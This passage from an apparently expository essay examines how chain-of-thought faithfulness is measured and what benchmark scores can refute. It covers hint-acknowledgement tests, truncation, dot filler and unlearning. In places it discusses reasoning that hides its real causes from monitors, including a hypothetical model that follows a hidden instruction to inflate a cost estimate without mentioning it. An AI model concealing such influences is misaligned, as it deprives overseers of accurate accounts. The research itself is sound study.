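Some of the 40 answers might have switched without the hint, because models choose tokens partly at random and any added sentence can change an answer. To estimate how often this happens, the tester can ask the questions a third time with a neutral sentence, such as "A Stanford professor wrote this question". If six answers switch to the option that the hint would have named, the hint probably caused only about 34 of the 40 switches. The acknowledgement rate is then 10/34, or 29 per cent, if all 10 acknowledgements came from those 34. If six of the acknowledgements came from the chance switches,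 the rate is 4/34, or 12 per cent. With only 40 switches, even the uncorrected rate of 25 per cent has an uncertainty range of about 14 to 40 per cent.

Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to reasoning models in 2025 and reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39 per cent of the time. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) tested how much such figures depend on the grader by grading the same 10,276 cases in three ways. In each case, one of 12 reasoning models had switched to a hinted wrong answer. The first grader was a program that searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same program, then passed any texts without a match to a panel of three language models. The third was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

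| Cases graded | Phrase search | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |

The comparison with the earlier 39 per cent is inexact because the prompts and model versions also differed. But within Young's data the graders judged identical texts, and changing the grader moved Qwen3.5-27B from first place among the 12 models to seventh.

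The graders disagreed most about hints that appeal to someone's opinion. The phrase search and panel found an acknowledgement in 97.3 per cent of these cases, and Claude found one in 53.9 per cent. A model might write that the professor suggests B, say it will check for itself, and then argue for B. The model has then mentioned the hint without saying that it relied on it. Claude's stricter question is closer to what faithfulness means, but Claude had to guess from the text whether the hint was a real reason or a passing remark. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep that kind of judgement out of such tests.

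### Leaving a cause out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can leave out a cause without misrepresenting the causes it includes. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the texts did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. They argue that many of these texts were incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a few sentences can't record everything that happens in a network.

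To support this, they had the models answer each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint. If n texts lead to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, this chance is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the professor hint, it came close to 90 per cent for one model, gemma-3-4b-it, with 16 texts. It stayed below 50 per cent for the other two, and hardly rose at all for hints hidden in metadata or in the formatting of the examples.

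Zaman and Srivastava say that the steady rise fits incompleteness but not occasional, random faithfulness. This is a mistake, because the formula can only rise with k. A model that mentioned the hint at random in one text out of ten would reach 81 per cent with 16 texts, while one that mentioned it in one text out of a thousand would reach less than 2 per cent. Different base rates could therefore also explain why some hints gave a nearly flat line. Users also ordinarily read one text, not the best of 16.

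Their second experiment is more informative. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the text. Let x be the question and c the chain of thought that the model writes for it. Let x′ be the question with the hint and c′ the chain of thought that the model then writes, in which it doesn't mention the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer,

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)
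indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10 per cent. Adding the hint but keeping the old text raises it to 25 per cent, a direct effect of 15 points. Keeping the old question but inserting the new text raises it to 40 per cent, an indirect effect of 30 points. In the real experiment with the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the texts influenced the answers.

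But a model's written reasoning can influence its answer and still mislead. If the professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided case for B, that case may then make B more likely. The stated arguments contributed to the answer, but a reader would not learn why the model chose them. This reasoning is unfaithful if faithfulness requires including every important reason, but not if it requires only that the stated reasons be real. Someone trying to catch a model taking instructions from the wrong person needs to know the reason that was left out.

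Zaman and Srivastava also disclose a serious weakness in their grader. Only 36 per cent of the texts it flagged as mentioning the hint actually did, and it found only 31 per cent of the real mentions. They repeated their comparisons with other measures using only texts that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

### Cutting and corrupting the chain of thought

The hint test checks whether a model's chain of thought reports a known cause of its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the chain of thought affects the answer. They cut it off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence as after the full chain, the later sentences probably made no difference. They also inserted mistakes and let the model continue.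 In the Huhulian problem, they changed 24 per cent to 20 per cent. The model then calculated 6 per cent, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67 per cent instead of the correct 7.2 per cent.

The experiments used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives scores for five of these sets. A score of 0 means the cut or mistake never changed the answer, and higher scores mean the answer depended more on the text.

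| Questions | Correct without text | Correct with text | Score when cut | Score with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain of thought changed more than 60 per cent of the answers on AQuA but less than 10 per cent on the three sets of science questions. A model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the larger one on seven of the eight sets. Lanham and colleagues concluded that models tend to produce less faithful reasoning as they become more capable.

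Bentham and colleagues gave a simpler explanation in the title of a 2024 paper, which describes unfaithfulness as "disguised accuracy". On ARC Easy, the model was right 96 per cent of the time with or without the text, so it must have given the same correct answer both times on at least 92 per cent of the questions. The text could not have changed more than 8 per cent of the answers, however closely the model followed it. Across the eight sets of questions, the score falls almost exactly in line with the rise in accuracy without the text. A larger model knows more of the answers beforehand, so it will get a lower score even if it follows its text as closely as a smaller model does on the questions it finds hard.

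Lanham and colleagues partly anticipated this, suggesting that models rely more on the text when they can't do the task without it. They also warned that a model that settles on its answer early may still explain it accurately. It may work out 30 per cent of 24 per cent internally and then write down the same calculation. The test measures reliance on the text, which is related to faithfulness but not identical to it.

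Parcalabescu and Frank raised another objection, which *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) develops. Altering the text doesn't change the knowledge stored in the network. If a tester deletes the sentence "metals conduct electricity", the model can still use the fact, so its answer may stay the same even if the sentence accurately reported its reasoning. If the tester inserts a false sentence, the model may follow it even though it would have reasoned differently on its own. According to this objection, such tests measure self-consistency, the agreement between a model's text and its answer, rather than the text's agreement with the model's internal process.

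This objection is strong when the network could have produced the answer without the written steps, but weaker when it could not, because the steps are then part of the process and altering them tests that process directly.

### Dots in place of reasoning

Even when an answer depends on having a chain of thought, the words may not matter, because each extra token lets the network do more computation, whatever the token is. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the chain of thought with rows of dots. The dots did not improve accuracy on any of the eight sets of questions, so extra computation did not explain the benefit of the text. They also had a model reword the text, in case the original wording contained a hidden code, and accuracy stayed about the same.

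Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that putting a row of dots before the answer can, in principle, help a transformer get it right. They trained a small transformer to detect whether a list contains three items whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items qualify, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. On lists of 12 three-digit items, the transformer was right every time with the dots and 66 per cent of the time when it answered at once, which is close to guessing.

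The researchers then retrained only the network's last attention layer to answer from fewer of the dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots available, so the network's internal states at the dots contained useful calculation, although someone reading the output would see only the dots.

The network did not easily learn to use the dots. Half its training examples contained written solutions, in a form that let it calculate every pair of items independently. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, the dots gave it no advantage. When the written solutions had later steps that depended on earlier ones, the network failed to learn to use dots in eight of nine runs. Dots also cannot take a transformer beyond the complexity class TC⁰, whereas a real chain of thought can. They suit problems that a network can split into parts and work on in parallel.

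The result from 2023 no longer holds for all large models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on two-fact addition from 21.1 to 24.1 per cent, and that counting up to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3 to 35.6 per cent. On a two-hop question about the position of letters, either kind of filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61 to 70 per cent. Filler placed before the question did not help, which suggests that the models used it to work on the problem. These modest gains are enough to refute the claim that ordinary language models cannot use meaningless tokens for hidden calculation. To show that a model needs the words in its chain of thought, a tester now has to include a condition with dots.

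### Unlearning a reasoning step

Tutek and colleagues respond to the self-consistency objection by changing the model instead of the text. They take one sentence from a chain of thought and briefly train the model to make that sentence less probable. They ask the question again without letting the model write out any reasoning before it answers. If the answer changes, they count the sentence as a faithful report of something the model uses. They count a whole chain of thought as faithful if this happens for at least one of its sentences.

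They tested four models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, and compared unlearning with inserting a mistake in the text. Unlearning changed the answer for between 22 and 71 per cent of the reasoning chains, depending on the model and the questions, while inserted mistakes did so for between 16 and 65 per cent. The two methods sometimes gave conflicting results for the same model. On difficult science questions, 64 per cent of LLaMA-3B's chains counted as faithful under unlearning and 31 per cent under inserted mistakes. For Phi-3 on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge puzzles, the figures were 22 and 50 per cent.

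Tutek and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound. The answer may stay the same because the explanation was false, because the unlearning failed, or because the model had a second way to reach the answer.

The figure could also be too high, because unlearning a sentence can affect more than that sentence. Unlearning one sentence changed between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the model's answers to other questions from the same set. If each sentence has a 3 per cent chance of changing the answer by accident, there is a 14 per cent chance that at least one sentence in a chain of five will. This effect is too small to explain most of the results, but it inflates the figure more for longer chains.

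The method has a narrower scope than its name suggests, because it can only use questions for which the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. It therefore shows whether the chain of thought describes knowledge that the network uses when it answers without one, and it excludes cases in which writing the chain of thought changed the answer.

People also rated how well each sentence supported the model's answer. Their ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning the sentence. The steps that affected the model's answer were generally not the ones people found convincing, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning.

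### Predicting behaviour from explanations

If an explanation is true, it should help someone predict what the model will do in other cases. Suppose a model says it chose one of two job applicants for having more experience. If the explanation is true, the model should choose the other applicant when a tester swaps their years of experience. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a test of this kind, in which researchers build the altered question from the factors that the model presented as decisive in its chain of thought.

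Jacovi and Goldberg describe an older version called forward simulation, in which people try to predict the model's decision from the input and the explanation. A fair test needs a comparison group that sees only the input. If people correctly predict 70 per cent of decisions without the explanation and 85 per cent with it, the explanation has added 15 percentage points.

The test can still give the wrong result, because an explanation may be useful for reasons unrelated to its claims. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn when to trust the system, even though its claims about which words mattered are all false. The altered questions should therefore test the explanation's claims, as swapping the applicants' experience does. Even then, the test covers only the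 factors named in the explanation. If the model also tends to choose whichever applicant comes first, swapping the experience might not reveal that.

This test is useful for refuting a claim because the prediction comes from the explanation itself, before the tester knows the result, and the tester only needs to be able to ask more questions.

### When the measures disagree

Zaman and Srivastava applied several tests to the same chains of thought. They replaced each chain that had failed the hint test with an ellipsis, which changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many conditions and up to 60 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. At least half of that model's chains also passed the unlearning test, in which the model is made to unlearn a reasoning step, wherever that test could be applied. Gemma-3-4b-it showed the opposite pattern, doing better on the ellipsis test and worse on the unlearning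 test.

Other studies have found similar disagreements. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two measures of faithfulness on explanations by four models. On a set of common-sense questions called ECQA, the two measures gave opposite results for 48 per cent of the explanations, about the rate expected if each result were decided by a coin flip. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that Parcalabescu and Frank had already found that different measures diverged on the same data.

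Some of this disagreement is expected because the tests measure different things. A model that leaves out a hint but relies heavily on its text and knows the stated facts would fail the hint test and pass the other two. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that the measures capture different aspects of faithfulness and recommends evaluating them together. It also warns that training a model to improve on one measure may not improve its results on the others.

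That is good advice for researchers, but it lets critics choose a test that a model fails and defenders choose one that it passes, while both say they have measured faithfulness. A refutation criterion therefore has to name the test, and the claim should be no broader than the test supports. For example, "models often fail to mention hints that change their answers" summarizes the results of a hint test better than "models' reasoning is unfaithful."

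### Wang's three hypotheses

The tests also bear on a more general question, which is whether the written text does the reasoning in the first place. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, sets out three answers:

| What mainly does the reasoning | What should happen if this is right |
|---|---|
| The visible text | Changing what the text says has the strongest effect on the answer, and the model commits itself to an answer as it writes the relevant step |
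| Latent states (the network's internal states as it works) | Changing those states has the strongest effect, and the model often commits itself before the text shows it |
| Extra computation of any kind | The same amount of computation gives most of the benefit, whether the model writes reasoning, writes filler or makes several attempts |

Most experiments cannot distinguish between these hypotheses, because asking a model for a chain of thought changes all three things at once. One experiment replaces the chain of thought with meaningless dots, and Wang counts the result as evidence for the extra-computation hypothesis. But Pfau and colleagues found useful calculation in the network's internal states at the dots, so their result fits the latent-state hypothesis just as well.

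Wang proposes an experiment with six conditions. The first is an ordinary run. In the second, researchers change a relevant step in the text, and in the third, they add text of the same length without the relevant content. In the fourth, they make a targeted change to the model's internal states, and in the fifth, they make a sham change of similar size. In the sixth, they only give the model more computation. The researchers must match the resources used across conditions and state beforehand which result would support each hypothesis.

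Wang favours latent states as the default explanation and names two findings that would weaken or overturn it. The first is that changes to the text have stronger effects than comparable changes to the internal states, in repeated experiments with matched computation. The second is that extra computation alone produces the gains credited to latent states.

Wang accepts two exceptions to the latent-state hypothesis. Visible text may contribute most when a task's success criteria include written steps, and extra computation may contribute most when a task requires a lot of searching. If researchers could decide which kind of task they had used after seeing the result, no result would count against the hypothesis. Wang avoids this problem in the paper's experiments by assigning the tasks beforehand. School mathematics problems were expected to favour latent states, questions requiring a written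 search plan to favour text, and harder mathematics to favour extra computation.

The results matched the assignments for all three models, though the better method led by only 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points. On the school problems, keeping the relevant internal states and corrupting the text did 4.9 points less harm than the reverse. On the questions with a written plan, keeping the text was better by 1.9 points. This is some evidence for the scheme, but the setup partly guaranteed the second result, since the researchers had made the written plan a condition of success. A stronger test would sort new tasks by an independent measure, such as how far accuracy falls when the model can't write anything, and then predict which method will do better.

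Even if Wang is right about latent states, it doesn't follow that chains of thought are unfaithful. Text that plays no part in producing an answer could still accurately describe the process that produced it, just as a thermometer can accurately show the temperature of a room without heating it.

### When the task needs the text

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that reasoning text is informative when the model needs to write it to complete the task. In a typical hint test, the model can copy the hinted answer without any calculation, so it need not write about the hint. But a model that cannot do a long calculation silently needs its chain of thought to keep track of the intermediate results. Wang reports that Emmons and colleagues similarly found chains of thought easier to monitor when harmful behaviour requires complex step-by-step computation.

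Language models need a chain of thought for some tasks. Sinha and colleagues found that the models they tested needed one to add up the numbers assigned to words in long lists, and Balesni and colleagues found that the models they trained needed one to combine two invented facts.

A model can depend on a chain of thought without using its content, as the small network with its dots showed. So the argument also requires showing that dots do not work as well as the text, that rewording the text does no harm, and that changing a step changes the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested all three on AQuA, the algebra problems. Their model got 28 per cent right without a chain of thought, not far above the 20 per cent expected from guessing, and 43 per cent with one. Dots did not help, rewording made little difference, and inserted mistakes often changed the answer. The best explanation is that the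 model was using the content of its chain of thought.

Other evidence, however, suggests that a model's answer does not always depend on its written steps. In the experiment by Dziri and colleagues, most of GPT-3's correct answers to large multiplications followed a mistake in the written steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes an experiment in which corrupting a step no longer had any effect from about 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the chain. The last part of a chain of thought may therefore summarise an answer that was already settled, even when the earlier part was necessary.

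The argument is also limited because a task may force a model to write out a calculation without forcing it to explain why it chose that calculation. For example, a model that inflates a cost estimate because of a hidden instruction may have to write out the sums without having to mention the instruction.

### Refutation criteria for faithful reasoning

The claim that language models' reasoning is never faithful has been refuted. Refuting it takes only a group of cases in which the text truthfully names a cause. In the example with 100 questions, there were 10 acknowledgements and about six chance switches, so at least about four of the acknowledgements must have been true. Young's results are much stronger. Claude, the strictest of the three graders, found that the text gave the hint as a reason in 69.7 per cent of more than 10,000 switches. To reject this evidence, a critic would have to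 hold that more than two-thirds of the switches happened by chance, or that Claude was wrong nearly every time it found an acknowledgement. Even the 39 per cent that people quote against DeepSeek-R1 is evidence that its reasoning is sometimes faithful.

The claim that models are not reliably faithful needs a rate and a grader:

No language model released before 2027 reliably acknowledges hints that change its answers. A model would refute this claim if, for each kind of hint, it gave the hint as a reason in at least 95 per cent of the cases where the hint changed its answer. The testers would use at least five kinds of hint, including two that nobody has published, and correct for answers that change by chance. They would count one chain of thought per question and use a grader that agrees with human readers on at least 95 per cent of the chains that give the hint as a reason, and on at least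 95 per cent of those that do not.

The hints must be unpublished because developers can train models to mention familiar ones. Human readers are acceptable here because they judge only the text's content, not its truth.

Three of the 12 models Young tested acknowledged at least 95 per cent of all hints according to the most lenient grader. None did according to the strictest grader, which gave the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, 89.9 per cent. The claim therefore stands for these models if their reasoning has to give the hint as a reason, though not by a wide margin for the best one. Some models' results may already refute it if a mention is enough, at least for familiar hints. A model that passes this test could still be unfaithful about other things.

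For tasks that need the text, Sinha and colleagues' exercise with words and numbers makes a convenient test:

No language model released before 2027 reliably uses the content of its chain of thought, even on tasks that it cannot do without one. The test task is to add up the numbers assigned to 50 words. The model must be right less than 5 per cent of the time when it answers at once or after a row of dots, and more than 90 per cent when it can write freely. The testers then stop it partway, add 7 to its latest running total and let it continue. A model refutes the claim if its final answer is exactly 7 too high in at least 90 per cent of 1,000 trials, not counting those in which it writes that it found and corrected the error.

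Requiring a particular wrong answer makes the test much stricter than checking only whether the answer changes. The same is true for swaps inside a network. Lanham and colleagues checked only whether the answer changed. Their results on AQuA refute the claim that models never use their written reasoning on tasks that are hard for them without it, but not the claim that models don't use it reliably. That second claim is still open, and anyone who can edit a model's chain of thought partway through could test it.

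## What benchmark scores can and cannot refute

People who say that language models can or cannot reason usually cite a benchmark, which is a set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. GSM8K, for example, contains more than 8,000 school mathematics problems, and a program checks the final number in each answer. A benchmark score describes a set of answers, and concluding from it that a model has or lacks an ability requires several further assumptions.

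### From a score to an ability

Suppose one person concludes that a model can reason mathematically because it got 95 per cent of a set of word problems right, and another concludes that a different model can't because it got 20 per cent. Each conclusion relies on some of the assumptions in this table.

| Assumption | What a high score may mean if it is false | What a low score may mean if it is false |
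|---|---|---|
| The items are sound | The answer key rewards a common mistake | The key marks correct answers wrong |
| No answers leaked | The model saw the answers in training | Leakage rarely lowers a score |
| No shortcut works | A superficial clue gave the answers away | The clue pointed to the wrong answers |
| The test draws out full effort | Poor effort does not raise a score | The model stopped early or ran out of room |
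| The construct is valid | The problems need something easier than the ability | The problems also need something else, such as specialist knowledge |

A high score can refute the claim that no model can solve such problems, provided the problems are sound and the answers had not leaked. The model's method doesn't matter, because the claim is only about solving the problems. If the model used a shortcut, a critic can fault the benchmark for using problems that were easier than they looked.

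The same score can't refute a claim about mechanism, such as the claim that models have no procedure for carrying digits. Refuting that claim takes evidence from inside the network, as with addition.

A low benchmark score does not establish that language models lack an ability. The test may be faulty, and even a fair test covers only the models that took it, under the conditions the testers chose. A low score can even refute the claim that no model can solve a certain kind of problem. If the answers could not be guessed, a model that solves 5 per cent of the problems shows that at least one model can solve some of them.

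### Faulty items

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected version of the hardest group of problems. Epoch AI released this version in June as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58 per cent. The real effect was probably smaller, since an error in a problem does not always change its answer, but nobody could have worked out how much smaller from the scores.

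SWE-bench Verified tests the code that models write to fix faults in real software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models failed most often and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500, so a programmer who solved every problem correctly might have scored only about 84 per cent.

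OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes a score near 100 per cent hard to interpret. If a test rejects correct solutions because it requires a detail that the problem description doesn't include, a model that has seen the original fix is more likely to pass than one that works out its own. Passing such a test may therefore be evidence of leakage.

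OpenAI chose its 138 problems because models did badly on them, so the share of faulty items among them is probably higher than in the rest of the set. This is a sensible way to look for errors, but it can distort a comparison. If testers recheck only the items a model fails, they will find the errors that lowered its score and miss those that raised it, so an audit should also include a random sample of the items the model passed.

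### What the harness adds

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's. Both scores came out on the same day, so further training can't explain the difference. It shows how much a test can understate what a model can do, a problem known as under-elicitation.

The lower score is also easy to misread because it penalises wasted moves by squaring the ratio of human to model actions. A model that solved every level but took 26 per cent more actions than the human reference player each time would score about 63 per cent, since 1/1.26² is 0.63. A model that solved 63 per cent of the levels, weighted by their value, as efficiently as the person would also score 63 per cent. The total therefore doesn't show whether a model understands all the games but wastes some moves, or fails many of them.

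The Next Web reported the result under the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. But keeping more of a session available, as the harness does, isn't enough to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. One way to see how much the harness contributes is to give it to a much weaker model. If that model still does badly, the harness isn't solving the games by itself. ARC Prize reasonably treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing companies, but a fair comparison between models doesn't necessarily measure what any one of them can do.

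Token limits can also lower a model's benchmark score. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) let Qwen3.5-27B reason about logic puzzles for up to 24,000 tokens. On the puzzles in their original wording, all its finished answers were correct, but its accuracy was only 87 per cent when unfinished answers counted as wrong. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, had 20 tokens to answer yes or no. On many puzzles it began to explain its reasoning instead and ran out of tokens. Someone who looked only at its accuracy would have mistaken a failure to follow the format for a failure to reason.

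### Construct validity

A benchmark may not measure the ability it is named for, even if every item is sound and the model performs as well as it can. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists have worried about it since the 1950s, because nobody can observe intelligence or a personality trait directly and compare it with the test.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks that had appeared at six leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 78.2 per cent defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent had any evidence of construct validity. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0 per cent, so for the rest a reader could not easily tell whether a difference between models was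 real or due to luck. When two people reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately well after allowing for chance.

AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score therefore does not predict how it will do with large numbers, which language models handle less well. This matters a great deal for claims about algorithmic execution, though it may not for claims about mathematical insight.

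Bean and colleagues also recommend testing the skills that a benchmark requires but is not meant to measure. If a reasoning test requires answers in a strict format, the testers should check separately whether the model can produce it. Testers take the same precaution when they ask for each single fact before a two-hop question.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks that researchers should start with a theory of what they want to measure. He compares three accounts of validity from psychology. The causal account requires that reasoning ability exist inside the system and cause the test scores. The inferential account requires that the evidence justify the conclusions people draw from a score. He prefers the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines an ability by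 its place in a network of expected relations with other abilities and tasks.

In people, for example, reasoning ability correlates with working memory, the capacity to keep information in mind while using it, but is supposed to be largely independent of emotional intelligence. Scores on a reasoning benchmark should show the same pattern across models. Freiesleben proposes that researchers first specify this network of relationships, then build tests for narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check whether the scores correlate as the network predicts. If they don't, either the tests or the network must change.

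This makes claims easier to refute because it forces researchers to make predictions. Someone who says that a model reasons well must also expect it to do well on other tests of reasoning, including very different ones. But the last step reintroduces the Duhem-Quine problem, as he acknowledges. He suggests doubting the benchmarks first, since their design is still immature. That seems right, though someone could use it to protect a favourite theory for a long time. Revising the network is riskier still, because on this account it changes the meaning of "reasoning", so a critic who does so after a model has passed is making a new claim.

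The network also can't settle claims about mechanism. Those claims fit the causal account, which Freiesleben rejects for language models partly because researchers have found internal mechanisms only for narrow behaviour such as addition. That is a good reason not to apply the causal account to reasoning in general, but researchers can still apply it to addition by swapping an internal quantity and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

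Almost all benchmark scores rise as models get bigger, so two benchmarks may correlate across models only because larger models do better on both. Similarly, children's reading ability correlates with their shoe size because both increase with age, and nobody would use that correlation to validate a reading test. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the statistical methods psychologists use on human test scores tend to extract a single dominant factor from benchmark results, and that this factor appears to be little more than model size.

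In his alternative, the structured capabilities model, a language model's size influences its capabilities, which in turn influence its scores, with an allowance for measurement error. On a large set of public results, his model predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to size. This makes it a useful check on the kind of correlations that the nomological account relies on. But it describes patterns across many language models, so it can't show that a particular one has or lacks a particular procedure.

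### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known attempt to conclude from benchmark scores that models do not reason is *GSM-Symbolic*, which came from Apple eight months before the Tower of Hanoi paper. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) suspected that models did well on GSM8K partly because its questions had leaked into their training data. They turned 100 of the questions into templates whose names and numbers a program could change, and generated 50 versions of each. They checked ten versions per template by hand, and looked again at any question that fewer than two models got right.

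A model that understands a problem about 12 apples should also solve it with 15. In a test of 25 models, nearly all did worse on versions of the problems with new names and numbers than on the originals, though the difference was negligible for GPT-4o. Scores also varied across the 50 sets of new questions, by more than 12 points for one model. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

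In a further test, they added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent. They suggested that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. The paper became one of the most cited pieces of evidence against reasoning in language models, and had millions of views according to *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, a statistical critique.

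The variation between sets is much weaker evidence than it looks. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of getting each question right, its score on a set of 100 will have a standard deviation of 4 points. Among 50 such sets, the best and worst scores will typically differ by about 18 points, so a gap of 12 points is no more than we would expect from a model that makes occasional mistakes. The gap does show that the mistakes are not all on the same few templates.

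The drop in scores from the originals to the new versions is more interesting. If each model were equally likely to do better or worse on the new versions, independently of the others, at least 21 of the 25 would do worse less than once in 2,000 times. But the models all faced the same questions, so their results were not independent. If the new versions were slightly harder, every model would tend to do worse on them.

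Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new versions of the questions were probably harder than the originals. They contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows some templates to be harder than others, and found a significant change for only eight. After they also allowed for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of those eight.

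A non-significant result doesn't show that a model had no drop at all, since 100 original questions are too few to detect a small one. The more useful part of the study tries to find out why the eight models did worse. The researchers changed the worked examples in the prompt, and in some versions asked for a short program and ran it. The models responded differently:

- For phi-2, the drop disappeared when a computer did the arithmetic, so its trouble seems to have been with large numbers.
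- For gemma-2b, it disappeared when the prompt asked for a list of the known quantities first, which suggests that the model had been losing track of them.
- Meta-Llama-3-8B often gave no answer at all when it had to use a new layout.
- For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the best explanation the researchers could find was that the models had learned the patterns of the original questions.

The last result supports the original suspicion, though only for two small models. Długosz and colleagues say that failures of arithmetic should not count as failures of reasoning. That is a fair reply to a claim about logical reasoning, but phi-2's errors are still evidence for the claim that models cannot execute algorithms.

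The irrelevant clauses raise a different problem, because a reader may have good reason to think them relevant. If a question mentions that four of the apricots on a tree are unusually small, a solver might reasonably wonder whether to leave them out. *GSM-Symbolic* treats subtracting them as a failure to reason, but the subtraction may be a guess about what the questioner wanted.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports an informal test of this explanation. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones. The accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by almost the same amount as in the original paper, where GPT-4o's accuracy had dropped from 94.9 to 63.0 per cent. The researchers then asked GPT-5.5 which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only those, 117 out of 945. On these questions, accuracy fell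 by at most 2 points, and none of the falls was distinguishable from zero.

The paper concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models. But GPT-4o, which was included in the original study, also did well on the filtered questions. If the filter is sound, the original findings reflected faulty questions, and progress in newer models explains little of the difference.

However, the filter relied on a language model to decide which clauses were irrelevant. Language models may tend to treat the same clauses as relevant, and if so, the filter would remove exactly the questions they get wrong. A second model kept 36 per cent of the questions instead of 12, and the drop still disappeared, which is somewhat reassuring. Human readers who did not know the purpose of the study would make a much better filter. Until someone uses them, the large drops of 2024 are poor evidence that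 models can't reason, and the disappearance of those drops is only moderately good evidence that they can.

### Competence-based evaluation

Jiang and Zhai want to replace the single benchmark score. Following Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, they say that a claim of competence covers a whole family of tasks, so a test should vary both the size and the wording of the problems.

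Their main example is about people standing in line. A program puts n people in a random order, writes a sentence for each pair of neighbours, and shuffles the sentences. With four people, a puzzle might read:

> Bob is in front of Cara. Amy is in front of Bob. Cara is in front of Dan. Is Amy in front of Dan?

The program then writes a second version of the puzzle. It reverses some of the sentences, so that "Cara is in front of Dan" becomes "Dan is behind Cara", and shuffles all the sentences again. The order of the people, the question and the answer stay the same. The test uses nine puzzle sizes, from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of puzzles at each size and equal numbers of yes and no answers.

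Their condition for competence is that the model answers every version of every puzzle correctly. Since a finite test can't establish that, they report a profile instead. Let R be the share of pairs in which the model gets both wordings right, D the share in which it gets both wrong, and U the share in which it gets exactly one right. Then

R + D + U = 1
average accuracy = R + U/2
agreement between wordings = R + D

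The profile contains information that the two accuracies do not. A model that gets 70 per cent right in each wording may get both right in anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent of pairs. The rate of agreement alone is also insufficient, because a model that always answers "yes" agrees with itself perfectly and is right half the time.

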